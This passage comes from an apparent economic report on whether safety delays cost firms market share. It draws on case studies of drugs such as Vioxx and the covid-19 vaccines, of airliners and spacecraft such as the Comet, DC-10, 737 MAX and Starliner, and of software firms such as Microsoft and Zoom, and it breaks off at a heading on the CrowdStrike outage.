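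L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025) examined 189 drugs approved in the United States between 2012 and 2023 that were not the first of their class. Only 22 sold more than their order of entry would predict, and most of those worked better than the first drug, were safer, or both. About a quarter of the 22 were safer but not more effective. The diabetes drug Farxiga, for example, lacked the warning about amputations that an earlier drug carried. None of the more than 40 late drugs from small companies sold more than predicted, so a small firm has less reason to expect a better product to make up for entering late.

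When drugs in a class don't clearly differ in quality, their market shares follow much the same pattern as those of the consumer brands in Urban and colleagues' study. For a class of three drugs, L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* uses a benchmark of 43% for the first entrant, 31% for the second and 26% for the third. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, found that first movers' share was about 23 percentage points higher than followers' over their first five years. McKinsey (2014) found an average advantage of only six points, but it compared first movers' share with an equal split of the market, which gives a smaller number than comparing it with followers' share. The McKinsey study covered 492 launches, according to Fierce Pharma's *First-to-market launch?*, and first movers that were not large drug companies got less than an equal share.

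For a safety delay, the length of the lead matters more than these averages. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* found a sizeable advantage for leads of three years or more and no meaningful one for leads of a year or less. In 2013 Schulze and Ringel, of the consultancy BCG, concluded that being best had historically been worth as much as being first but was by then worth less. Reuters Events describes their sample as 53 drugs in 15 classes. A superior drug that arrived two to five years after the first achieved 38% of the best-case value, and one that arrived more than five years after achieved about 17%. The sample included only classes in which at least one drug sold more than $600 million a year, so it leaves out races for markets that turned out to be small.

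L.E.K. Consulting also found a drop after two years. Followers that launched within two years of the first drug averaged about $1.12 billion in American sales in their fifth year, compared with $380 million for later ones. Companies hurry towards diseases with many patients, so part of that gap may exist because the quick followers entered larger markets.

Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, come closest to estimating how much market share a drug loses for each month of delay. They studied 50 drugs approved between 1988 and 2009 that were second, third or fourth in their class and little or no better than the drugs before them. Their formula predicts a drug's highest monthly share in its first four years. The figures below assume that each drug has average promotional spending for its order of entry and that a third drug eventually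 enters after the second.

| Gap behind the previous drug | Second drug's peak share | Third drug's peak share |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 40% | 18% |
| Two years | 34% | 17% |

The second drug loses 0.9 points for each extra quarter of delay, or 0.6 points for a two-month safety step. By the position test, that step is worthwhile if it removes more than a 2% chance of a failure that would lose the drug 30 points. The third drug loses only about 0.2 points a quarter. A drug that falls from second to third loses much more, 17 points at a two-year gap. Order alone doesn't explain all of that drop, because about 11 of the points are associated with the third drug's smaller share of promotion.

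A company could therefore offset a quarter's delay by raising its share of promotional spending by two percentage points, if promotion causes the extra sales. Régnier and Ridley tested whether companies were instead promoting the drugs they expected to succeed, and found no sign of it. Their sample is small, with only 13 third entrants, and they deliberately left out drugs like Lipitor. The formula suits a safety delay that makes no difference doctors would notice in the finished product.

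### Covid-19 vaccines and a gap of one week

In September 2020, during an extremely close race, Moderna slowed recruitment for its final covid-19 vaccine trial to enrol more people from ethnic minorities, whom the disease was hitting especially hard. This was a safety step because a broader trial gives better evidence of how a vaccine works, and what harm it does, in the people who will receive it. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said he would rather have a more diverse trial and take an extra week.

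Moderna and Pfizer both started their final trials on 27 July, but the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, on 18 December. The dosing schedule could account for the whole gap, because the FDA wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose, and Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart while Moderna gave them four weeks apart. Moderna's slower recruitment may therefore have delayed its authorisation by about a week at most, and possibly not at all.

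AstraZeneca stopped for longer. It paused its trials on 6 September after a volunteer in Britain fell ill, and didn't resume its American trial until 23 October. Its later market position depends heavily on the measure used. The worldwide figures here come from the companies themselves.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US doses by May 2023 | About 60% | About 37% | None |
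| Doses supplied worldwide in 2021 | About 2.6 billion | About 0.8 billion | About 2.5 billion |
| Vaccine sales in 2021 | $37 billion | $18 billion | $4 billion |

Moderna's lost week probably explains very little of Pfizer's lead. Vaccines were scarce that winter, and the US government had ordered both in advance through Operation Warp Speed, so buyers took every dose that either company could deliver, and Pfizer could make more. Pfizer's vaccine was also authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds in May 2021, 13 months before Moderna could sell to that age group, because the FDA spent longer examining reports of heart inflammation after Moderna's vaccine. That delay was much longer and continued after supplies had become plentiful, so it is more likely to have reduced Moderna's market share.

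The American pause delayed AstraZeneca's trial by almost seven weeks. The company reported results in late March 2021, when three other vaccines already had authorisation. Without the pause it might have reported in early February, still well behind Pfizer and Moderna. A dosing mistake in its earlier trials and reports of rare blood clots also hurt the vaccine's prospects, and it never received American authorisation. Elsewhere AstraZeneca and its partners supplied a large share of the world's vaccinations, about as many doses as Pfizer, but mostly at cost, so AstraZeneca made little profit from them.

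### Withdrawn drugs and their rivals

Bayer's statin cerivastatin (Baycol) went on sale shortly after Lipitor. It could cause severe muscle breakdown, especially at high doses or when taken with gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. Bayer introduced a higher dose in 2000 and withdrew the drug in August 2001, after reports of 31 deaths in the United States. It paid more than $1 billion to settle claims. Patients mostly moved to other statins, and Lipitor's sales rose from $6.4 billion in 2001 to $8.0 billion in 2002. Lipitor's sales were already growing quickly, so patients switching from cerivastatin account for only part of the rise, but the failure did not turn patients away from statins in general.

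Rofecoxib (Vioxx) did more damage to its drug class. Merck launched it in 1999, a few months after celecoxib (Celebrex), which Pfizer later acquired. Both relieve pain with less risk of stomach bleeding than older drugs. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that heart attacks were at least four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, and it kept selling Vioxx without completing a large trial designed to test this. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented bowel growths found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

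In 2000, Merck neither ran a heart trial of Vioxx nor issued a much stronger warning. Either step would have sent patients to Celebrex and reduced Merck's market share. Vioxx sold $2.5 billion in 2003 and more than $10 billion over its life. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, paid another $950 million in 2011 over its marketing, and spent over $1 billion on lawyers. Its shares fell by 27% on the day of the withdrawal, a loss of about $27 billion. That loss includes the profits investors had expected from future sales of Vioxx, some of which an honest heart trial would also have eliminated. Even so, the 27% fall is far larger than the 1% that a serious accident cost the average airline.

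Celebrex's sales fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005, even though it had lost its main competitor. In December 2004 a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking high doses of Celebrex, so the drop is not clear evidence that one firm's failure drives buyers away from every brand. Doctors had reason to suspect the whole class of drugs. Statins were different, because cerivastatin had been much more dangerous than the others. A cautious firm can expect to gain customers from a rival's failure only if buyers can tell the two products apart.

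Rushed regulatory review can also raise the risk of a failure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on applications by fixed dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind. Because companies withdrew so few drugs, the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed some of the data.

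If the effect is real, the deadlines may have hurt companies on balance too. Under Régnier and Ridley's formula, another month of review lowers the peak share of the second drug in a class by 0.3 percentage points. For a drug with a 34% share, the extra month would offset that loss if it lowered the chance of withdrawal by about 0.9 percentage points.

### Rules that bind every company

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to clear the drug without better evidence. Richardson-Merrell, which wanted to sell it in the United States, lost over a year of sales but avoided most of the liability that a launch would have brought.

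Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set time. Congress then amended the law to require companies to get the agency's approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In 1973 Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he attributed most of the decline to the amendments. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients often got new drugs years earlier, a difference he called the "drug lag".

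Critics replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too, perhaps because chemists had already found the easiest drugs. Many of the missing drugs might also have been useless, since companies no longer had a reason to launch drugs they couldn't show were effective. The comparison with Britain partly answers these objections, because both countries drew on the same science, but it can't show how many of the drugs that reached America late were worth having sooner.

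If the law adds a year to every company's trials, the gap between the first and second drug stays the same, so neither company loses its position. Both still lose a year of profit, often while their patents are running out. Congress responded in 1984 by letting companies recover some of the patent time they lose to testing and review.

A rule leaves the gap between rivals unchanged only if it covers every way of developing the product. The NIH rules of 1976 did not, and in the insulin race they shifted the advantage to a company whose method was exempt. Yi notes that critics at the time also worried about privately funded research, which did not have to follow the rules.

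The same regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. A set of trials that costs $50 million would take 1% of a year's revenue from a company with $5 billion in sales, but half from one with $100 million. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies and had a more moderate effect on larger ones. The larger companies more than made up for their decline with extra sales, because they faced less competition from the smaller ones.

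## Case evidence from aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft makers, like drug companies, can't sell a product until a regulator approves it. But their main customers are airlines that order years ahead, and news of a fatal crash spreads within hours. Falling behind is also expensive. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, notes that manufacturers may sell a design for decades and that doubling output cuts the cost of each aircraft by as much as 20%. The cost of developing an airliner has risen from about $3 million for the DC-3 in the 1930s to more than $20 billion for recent models. Mowery writes that once a maker commits to a design, it must reach the market quickly.

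| First into service | Second into service | Gap | Aircraft built or missions flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet, 1952 | Boeing 707, 1958 | 6 years | 114 and more than 850 |
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10, 1971 | Lockheed L-1011, 1972 | 9 months | 446 and 250 |
| Airbus A320neo, 2016 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | 16 months | 4,855 and 2,515 by October 2026 |
| SpaceX Crew Dragon, 2020 | Boeing Starliner, 2024 (test flight) | 4 years | 12 and 0 routine crew missions |

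The competitor that entered service first did better in three of these contests, but none of the four followers was late mainly because it chose to be more careful than its rival. The cases are also famous, so they can't show how often caution is an advantage.

### The Comet and the 707

The British company de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946, and the airline BOAC put it into service on 2 May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner. It cruised about twice as high as earlier airliners, so its cabin had to withstand about 50% more pressure than usual. De Havilland knew it was going beyond past experience. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times that pressure.

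On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee of experts listed every cause they could think of. They considered fire the most likely, and they took specific steps against metal fatigue only in the wings. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had found the cause and ships were still recovering wreckage. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

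Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real and the rest simulated. De Havilland had expected it to last for 10,000. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

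De Havilland had run a similar test in 1953, but its cabin section survived about 16,000 cycles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains why in its case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. De Havilland had already used the section in strength tests at double pressure, which had stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never been put under that pressure.

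Before the first of these two crashes, the problem was mostly ignorance. The court of inquiry found that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice and did not blame the company. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* rightly calls it a misconception that fatigue was unknown, since engineers were already testing wings for it. But they believed that a cabin able to survive twice its normal pressure would not fail from fatigue in normal use. Correcting this belief required a different test, rather than more time for the tests de Havilland had planned.

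The decision to resume flights looks more like haste. BOAC had stopped flights for ten weeks, about as long as the tank test later took between the decision on 18 April to run it and the bursting of the cabin in late June. If the engineers had started the test right after the Elba crash, they could have found the fault at about the time flights resumed, and the Naples crash could have been avoided. But nobody had yet seen a reason to test the whole cabin, so a longer pause would have helped only if it had led someone to run that test.

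The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, three weeks before the 707. By then, Boeing had had more than three years to study the British findings. A 1956 British rule also required makers to test a complete cabin for fatigue, using one that had not been through strength tests. The FAA describes the 707 as *fail-safe*, meaning that if one part cracks, others can carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. A film in the Periscope Film archive shows engineers dropping blades through pressurised panels and improving the design until the panels no longer tore open.

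It is harder to tell how much of this Boeing learned from the Comet. The company committed $16 million to a jet prototype in April 1952, before the Comet carried paying passengers, and rolled the aircraft out five weeks after the Naples crash, so some of its work on fail-safe structures may not have drawn on the British inquiry. But the inquiry's results were public, and Boeing could check its design against them without suffering a disaster of its own.

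The Comet might have lost its lead even without the crashes. The 707 was faster and carried about twice as many passengers as the Comet 4. FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the airliner to the KC-135, a military transport, and notes that Boeing shared development costs with that programme. Pan American, which had ordered a larger version of the Comet in 1952, bought 45 American jets in 1955, 20 of them 707s. The case resembles maturation, in that a better product arrived later, but de Havilland also lost four years to the crashes, when it could have sold jets with little competition.

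### The DC-10 and the L-1011

McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed both launched three-engined wide-body airliners in 1968, aimed at largely the same airlines. The cargo doors on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 opened outward. This saved space inside, but air pressure pushed the doors outward in flight, so strong latches had to hold them shut. If a door came off, air would rush out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above could collapse the floor and damage the control cables that ran through it.

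McDonnell Douglas had early notice that a cargo door failure could collapse the DC-10's floor. During a pressure test on the ground in 1970, a door blew open and part of the floor collapsed. Engineers modified the door, and American Airlines began flying the DC-10 in August 1971. On 12 June 1972, a door came off one of the airline's DC-10s over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged the controls, but the pilots landed the plane and all 67 people aboard survived.

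American accident investigators recommended a better lock, and vents to equalise the pressure above and below the floor. But the FAA issued no binding order. Its head had agreed with the president of Douglas, the McDonnell Douglas division that made the DC-10, that the company would ask airlines to modify the doors. Two weeks after the incident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage, warned in a memo that more doors would inevitably open and usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not send the warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared having to pay for the changes.

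On 3 March 1974 a door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. Factory records wrongly listed one of the recommended changes to the door as done. The FAA then made the door changes compulsory and later required stronger or better-vented floors in wide-body aircraft.

The safety step was a repair to DC-10s already in service, so it need not have delayed the aircraft's launch. It would have cost money, taken aircraft out of use and drawn attention to the fault while the two makers were competing for orders. Twenty months passed between the Windsor warning and the Paris crash, long enough to modify a fleet that was still small.

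Lockheed's delay came from its engine supplier, not from the door. It had chosen Rolls-Royce as its only supplier, and Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in February 1971 because of the cost of developing the engine. The British government rescued Rolls-Royce, and Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep Lockheed going. The L-1011 entered service in April 1972, almost nine months after the DC-10.

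The less carefully designed aircraft still sold more. McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers, while Lockheed built 250 L-1011s. If both followed Mowery's learning curve and all else was equal, the last DC-10 cost about a sixth less to build than the last L-1011. But the door fault didn't cause this advantage. McDonnell Douglas had a long-range version in service by the end of 1972, whereas Lockheed had none until 1979, so a safer DC-10 door would not have given airlines a reason to prefer the L-1011.

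Neither company prospered. Lockheed needed to sell about 500 aircraft to break even, lost roughly $2.5 billion and left the airliner business. By most accounts, McDonnell Douglas also failed to recover its costs. The DC-10 suffered another disaster in 1979, when an engine fell off an aircraft leaving Chicago and 273 people died. Investigators blamed damage from an airline's maintenance method, but the FAA grounded the type for five weeks, and its reputation suffered again. The contest shows that a firm can neglect a known danger and still outsell a rival, but not that the neglect helped, since the two makers had divided a market that was probably too small for both.

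### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus started selling the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft for the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, told Boeing that it was close to a large order with Airbus. In July 2011 American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing's board had not yet approved. The board approved the 737 MAX in August. Boeing was responding to a real threat, but its decision to update an old design did not determine how safe the update would be.

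The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the aircraft handle differently at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had used two sensors for a similar system on a military tanker.

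A US House committee investigation found in 2020 that schedule and cost pressures had shaped Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and it left the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It also made MCAS more powerful during development without properly explaining the change to the FAA, which had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees.

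On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor and worked on new software, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

The grounding and its aftermath cost Boeing roughly $20 billion in compensation, fines, extra production costs and other direct costs. The discount promised to Southwest would have cost $200 million on 200 aircraft. Paying it would have been profitable if doing so lowered the chance of a $20 billion failure by more than one percentage point. Redesign and training would have added other costs, and a longer development might have lost sales, but these losses would have had to be very large for the shortcuts to make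 financial sense.

The MAX's market position had weakened before anyone knew about its faults. The delivery figures below include older versions of each aircraft family because both makers were still selling them in 2018.

| | Boeing 737 | Airbus A320 | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for new-engine versions to the end of 2018 | About 5,000 | About 6,500 | 43% |
| Net orders for new-engine versions, 2019 to 2024 | About 1,400 | More than 4,000 | About 25% |
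| Deliveries in 2018 | 580 | 626 | 48% |
| Deliveries in 2020 | 43 | 446 | 9% |
| Deliveries in 2025 | 447 | 607 | 42% |

By the end of 2018, Boeing was about 750 orders short of an equal split with Airbus. It had started selling later and had no close match for the A321neo, the largest A320neo model. If Boeing had kept its 43% share over the next six years, it would have won roughly 1,000 more net orders than it did. The crashes probably account for much of that gap, but the pandemic also led airlines to cancel orders, and demand for the A321neo kept growing.

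Boeing's share of deliveries recovered much further than its share of orders, but Boeing had another failure during the recovery. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. MAX deliveries fell from 387 in 2023 to 260 in 2024, partly because of a seven-week strike, then rose to 440 in 2025.

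Boeing's monthly 737 MAX production was between 42 and 47 in June 2026, and the company had 4,870 unfilled orders (Corry, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, 2026). Its 737 deliveries totaled 367 in the first nine months of the year, and it expected to miss its goal of 500 (EconoTimes, *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027*, 2026). MAX deliveries then fell from 43 in September to 32 in October (TecStudio, *Boeing entrega 49 aviões em outubro*, 2026), the lowest monthly total since November 2025 (KIRO 7, *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025*, 2026).

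Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47* reported that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, attributed the slow progress towards a steady 47 a month to wing production, so this latest shortfall should not be blamed on the FAA's limit. The failures of 2018 to 2024 may still have contributed indirectly, by disrupting suppliers and leaving Boeing with less money to invest, but the size of that effect can't be determined from monthly deliveries.

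### Starliner and Crew Dragon

In September 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station and expected both to be ready in 2017. Boeing's contract for Starliner was worth $4.2 billion, and SpaceX's for Crew Dragon was worth $2.6 billion. The two companies started at the same time, but SpaceX had more experience because it had been flying cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon since 2012.

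NASA let SpaceX and Boeing each decide how to show that their capsules could escape from a failing rocket in flight. SpaceX used a real launch, while Boeing relied on a ground test and analysis. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, exploded during a ground test of its escape engines in April 2019, six weeks after its first successful flight without a crew. Engineers traced the explosion to a leaking valve and replaced the valves with seals that burst open only when needed. SpaceX completed the escape test in January 2020 and launched two astronauts that May.

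SpaceX had hoped to fly astronauts in mid-2019, but the explosion and other problems, including work on the parachutes, delayed the flight by about ten months. The extra escape test caused only part of that delay. The ground test also exposed a fault that could have killed a crew, while nobody was aboard.

Boeing's Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and failed to reach the International Space Station because its clock was wrong by 11 hours. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide as they separated. Boeing had tested the software in pieces because, a manager said afterwards, a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Repeating the flight cost Boeing about $410 million, and stuck valves delayed it further. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, 29 months after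 the first attempt.

Starliner carried its first astronauts in June 2024, but several thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September and returned the two astronauts on a Crew Dragon the following March, after more than nine months in space instead of the planned eight days or so. Starliner landed safely, so its crew would probably have survived the trip, but this doesn't show that NASA's caution was a mistake, because its engineers could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave.

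By late 2026 SpaceX had completed 12 routine crew missions for NASA, while Boeing had completed none and had lost more than $2 billion on Starliner. The next Starliner will fly no earlier than January 2027 and will carry only cargo. More testing may have delayed SpaceX by some months, but it still kept its lead. Boeing lost far more time to faults it found in flight than a complete software test would have taken. The thruster trouble was harder to reproduce on the ground, so better software testing alone would not have closed the four-year gap.

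### Order books, regulators and public accidents

Boeing recovered after 2020 in large part because Airbus had such a long backlog. At the end of 2018 Airbus had almost 5,900 unfilled orders for the A320neo, more than nine years of work at that year's delivery rate. An airline that cancelled a MAX could not get an Airbus soon unless another customer gave up its place. Airlines also save money by flying one family of aircraft, because they can use the same pilots, mechanics and spare parts across the fleet. With only two large suppliers to choose from, many customers waited for Boeing to fix the MAX.

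The same queues reduce the market share a maker loses from a short safety delay. If an airline has to wait several years for either maker's aircraft, a two-month delay gives it little reason to change suppliers. The airline may still demand compensation, and the maker gets paid later, so the delay hurts the maker's profit more than its market position. A delay before the first big orders is more dangerous. In 2011 American Airlines could still choose freely, and Boeing could have lost it as a customer for decades. De Havilland was similarly exposed in 1954, when most airlines had yet to buy a jet.

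NASA protected the losing company, Boeing, more deliberately. It paid for two spacecraft so that it could keep flying if one failed. That is why Boeing still has a contract and why the astronauts had another way home. In the race models' terms, second place had value because the buyer wanted a second supplier.

Outside certification should stop a maker from gaining time by skipping a test, but only if the regulator knows what to test and can act on the results. British regulators shared de Havilland's mistake about fatigue, and the FAA accepted a voluntary repair of the DC-10. Under the rules, the MAX also counted as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet every modern standard, as it would have with an entirely new design. A rule that applies to every firm can therefore favour one that changes an old product over one that replaces it.

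The private cost of a failure can also be much higher for an aircraft maker than for an airline. The average serious accident cost airlines about 1% of their value, whereas the direct costs of the MAX crashes were $20 billion, or about 8% of Boeing's value before the second crash. Regulators ground a whole type of aircraft if they suspect its design, so two crashes stopped deliveries of hundreds of other aircraft. Investigators also publish what went wrong, which makes it hard for a maker to keep selling aircraft with the same fault and lets its rivals avoid it.

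## Case evidence from software and driverless cars

A software firm that discovers a fault after launch can send a correction, or patch, to every customer overnight for almost nothing, while an aircraft maker may have to repair hundreds of machines one by one. Most software also needs no regulator's approval, so only the firm's managers decide how long to test it.

### Why software firms ship early

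Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that insecure software often wins its market for economic reasons. Software tends to have strong network effects, and people who have learned one system find it hard to switch, so the first firm to build a large user base is difficult to displace. In such markets, Anderson thought it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can put a firm at a disadvantage, because it makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract users.

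Buyers also have trouble judging security. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers at first offer the average, $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell and the price falls to $1,000. A firm that spends a year making its program secure has the same trouble getting paid for that work. Outside evaluation could help, but Anderson warned that firms will look for lenient evaluators if they choose and pay them themselves.

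His argument is stronger on lock-in than on launching first. Apple's Macintosh came out before Windows, but Microsoft still won most of the market. In the study of 45 office products and consumer durables described earlier, pioneers generally survived for less time where network effects were stronger. A delay is most dangerous when a rival could use it to build the larger user base.

### The economics of patching

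Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in patching it later. A patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand customers install it or a million. The firm therefore has a reason to serve a larger market earlier, with more faults, and to patch more afterwards. A simple version has the firm maximise

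N·[v·(T − t) − c·B(t)·(1 − r)] − P(r)

Here N is the number of customers, v is the program's monthly value to each customer, and T is the month in which it becomes obsolete. The firm tests for t months, after which B(t) faults remain. Each fault would do c dollars of harm to each customer, but patches prevent a share r of that harm at a total cost of P(r). Customers know about the faults and pay less because of them. Testing takes the firm time but no money.

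If testing removes faults at a steady rate β, and P(r) = k·r/(1 − r), the firm does best when

1 − r = kβ/(Nv)

B(t) = Nv²/(kcβ²)

The number of faults at launch is then proportional to the number of customers, as long as some testing and some patching are worthwhile. In the example below, the program starts with 1,000 faults, v is $10, c is $1, β is 0.2 a month and k is $10 million.

| Customers | Months of testing | Faults at launch | Harm prevented by patches | Cost of patching |
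|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 11.5 | 100 | 50% | $10m |
| 800,000 | 8.0 | 200 | 75% | $30m |
| 1,600,000 | 4.6 | 400 | 87.5% | $70m |

Each customer suffers $50 of harm in every row, but customers in a larger market get the program sooner. If the firm had to repair each copy separately, as car makers do, repair costs would grow with the number of customers, and market size would no longer affect the launch date.

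Arora and his co-authors also found that a software monopolist launches later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. A monopolist's high price keeps some buyers out, leaving fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patches. An earlier version of the paper, *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003), also considered a market with a competitor. In that case, the firm whose product customers value more launches earlier and with more faults than a monopolist would, and invests more in patching.

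These results depend on customers knowing about the faults. If the 400,000 customers in the first row notice only half the harm, the firm tests for 3.5 months less and launches with 200 faults instead of 100. The results also depend on patches arriving before most of the harm is done. If half the harm always happens before anyone finds the fault, the firm tests for 11.5 months in all three rows.

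Even a good patch may arrive too late or go unused. Microsoft released a patch for a fault in Windows in July 2003, but the Blaster worm still infected huge numbers of unpatched computers that August. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that how quickly a firm writes patches depends on other firms with the same flaw, both rivals and firms in other markets.

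### Microsoft's security halt

Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web-server software in 2001. The consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division then stopped developing features while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for faults. Microsoft had planned a one-month pause, but the work took about two months and cost roughly $100 million, or a third of one per cent of that year's revenue.

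Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers before and after the halt. Microsoft had launched Windows XP in October 2001, so computer makers had a new version to sell during the halt. Customers also owned programs that ran only on Windows. In the profit test, s was close to zero, so the episode provides little evidence of how much a two-month halt would hurt a firm in a close race.

Microsoft faced more competition in servers, where the free operating system Linux was growing quickly. The halt delayed Windows Server 2003, which came out that April. But Linux gained much of its share from older Unix systems, and Windows kept growing too.

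The halt improved the product without making it secure. Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. But the new system also had the fault that Blaster exploited. Anderson had explained that in a program with a million faults, an attacker who finds only one will probably find one that the defenders haven't, even if they have done 10,000 times as much testing.

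### Windows Vista

Microsoft first planned to release Windows Vista, the successor to Windows XP, in late 2003. It reached businesses in November 2006 and consumers in January 2007, about three years late. Security work took place throughout that period, but the overlap alone does not show that it caused the delay.

In 2003 and 2004 Microsoft moved engineers from Vista to Service Pack 2, a free security update for XP. But by the summer of 2004 Vista had become so tangled that managers decided to discard much of the code and start again from Windows Server 2003. Had the engineers stayed on Vista, they would have been adding to code that Microsoft was about to discard, so moving them probably delayed the launch by much less than the time they spent on the update. The delay most clearly linked to security was the last one, when Microsoft postponed the launch from the 2006 Christmas season to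 January to spend a few more weeks improving quality, including security. That postponement accounts for perhaps two of the about 37 months of delay.

Windows lost little of its market even with the full three-year delay. Apple gained share from a low base, but most people who didn't have Vista were using XP, also a Microsoft product. Vista's security may have hurt its sales more than the delay did. Vista kept asking users to approve changes to their computers, which many hated. A Microsoft manager, David Cross, said in 2008 that the prompts were meant to annoy people, so that developers would write programs that triggered fewer of them. This made work harder for developers, as Anderson had predicted security would.

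### Zoom's 90-day freeze

The video-calling company Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers broke into meetings, and Zoom turned out to have exaggerated how well it encrypted calls. New York City's schools told teachers to stop using it. On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that the company would add no new features for 90 days and would put all its engineers to work on safety and privacy.

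| | Before or early in the freeze | During or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily meeting participants | 200 million (March 2020) | 300 million (April 2020) |
| Quarterly revenue | $328 million (to April) | $664 million (to July) |
| Customers with more than ten employees | 265,400 (end of April) | 370,200 (end of July) |

Zoom's rivals grew too. Microsoft Teams went from 44 million daily users in March to 115 million in October. Zoom counted a person again for each meeting they joined, so we can't tell from the two companies' figures which one gained share.

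The pandemic explains most of Zoom's growth, but the freeze also did the company little harm because the service stayed on sale. Customers that spring wanted reliable calls far more than new features. They could also easily see the fixes, because Zoom required passwords for more meetings and made guests wait until the host let them in. New York's schools allowed Zoom again in May, after the company had made changes for them, so the safety work helped win back at least one large customer. A firm that has to withhold its main product for 90 days would have much more to lose.

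### The CrowdStrike outage

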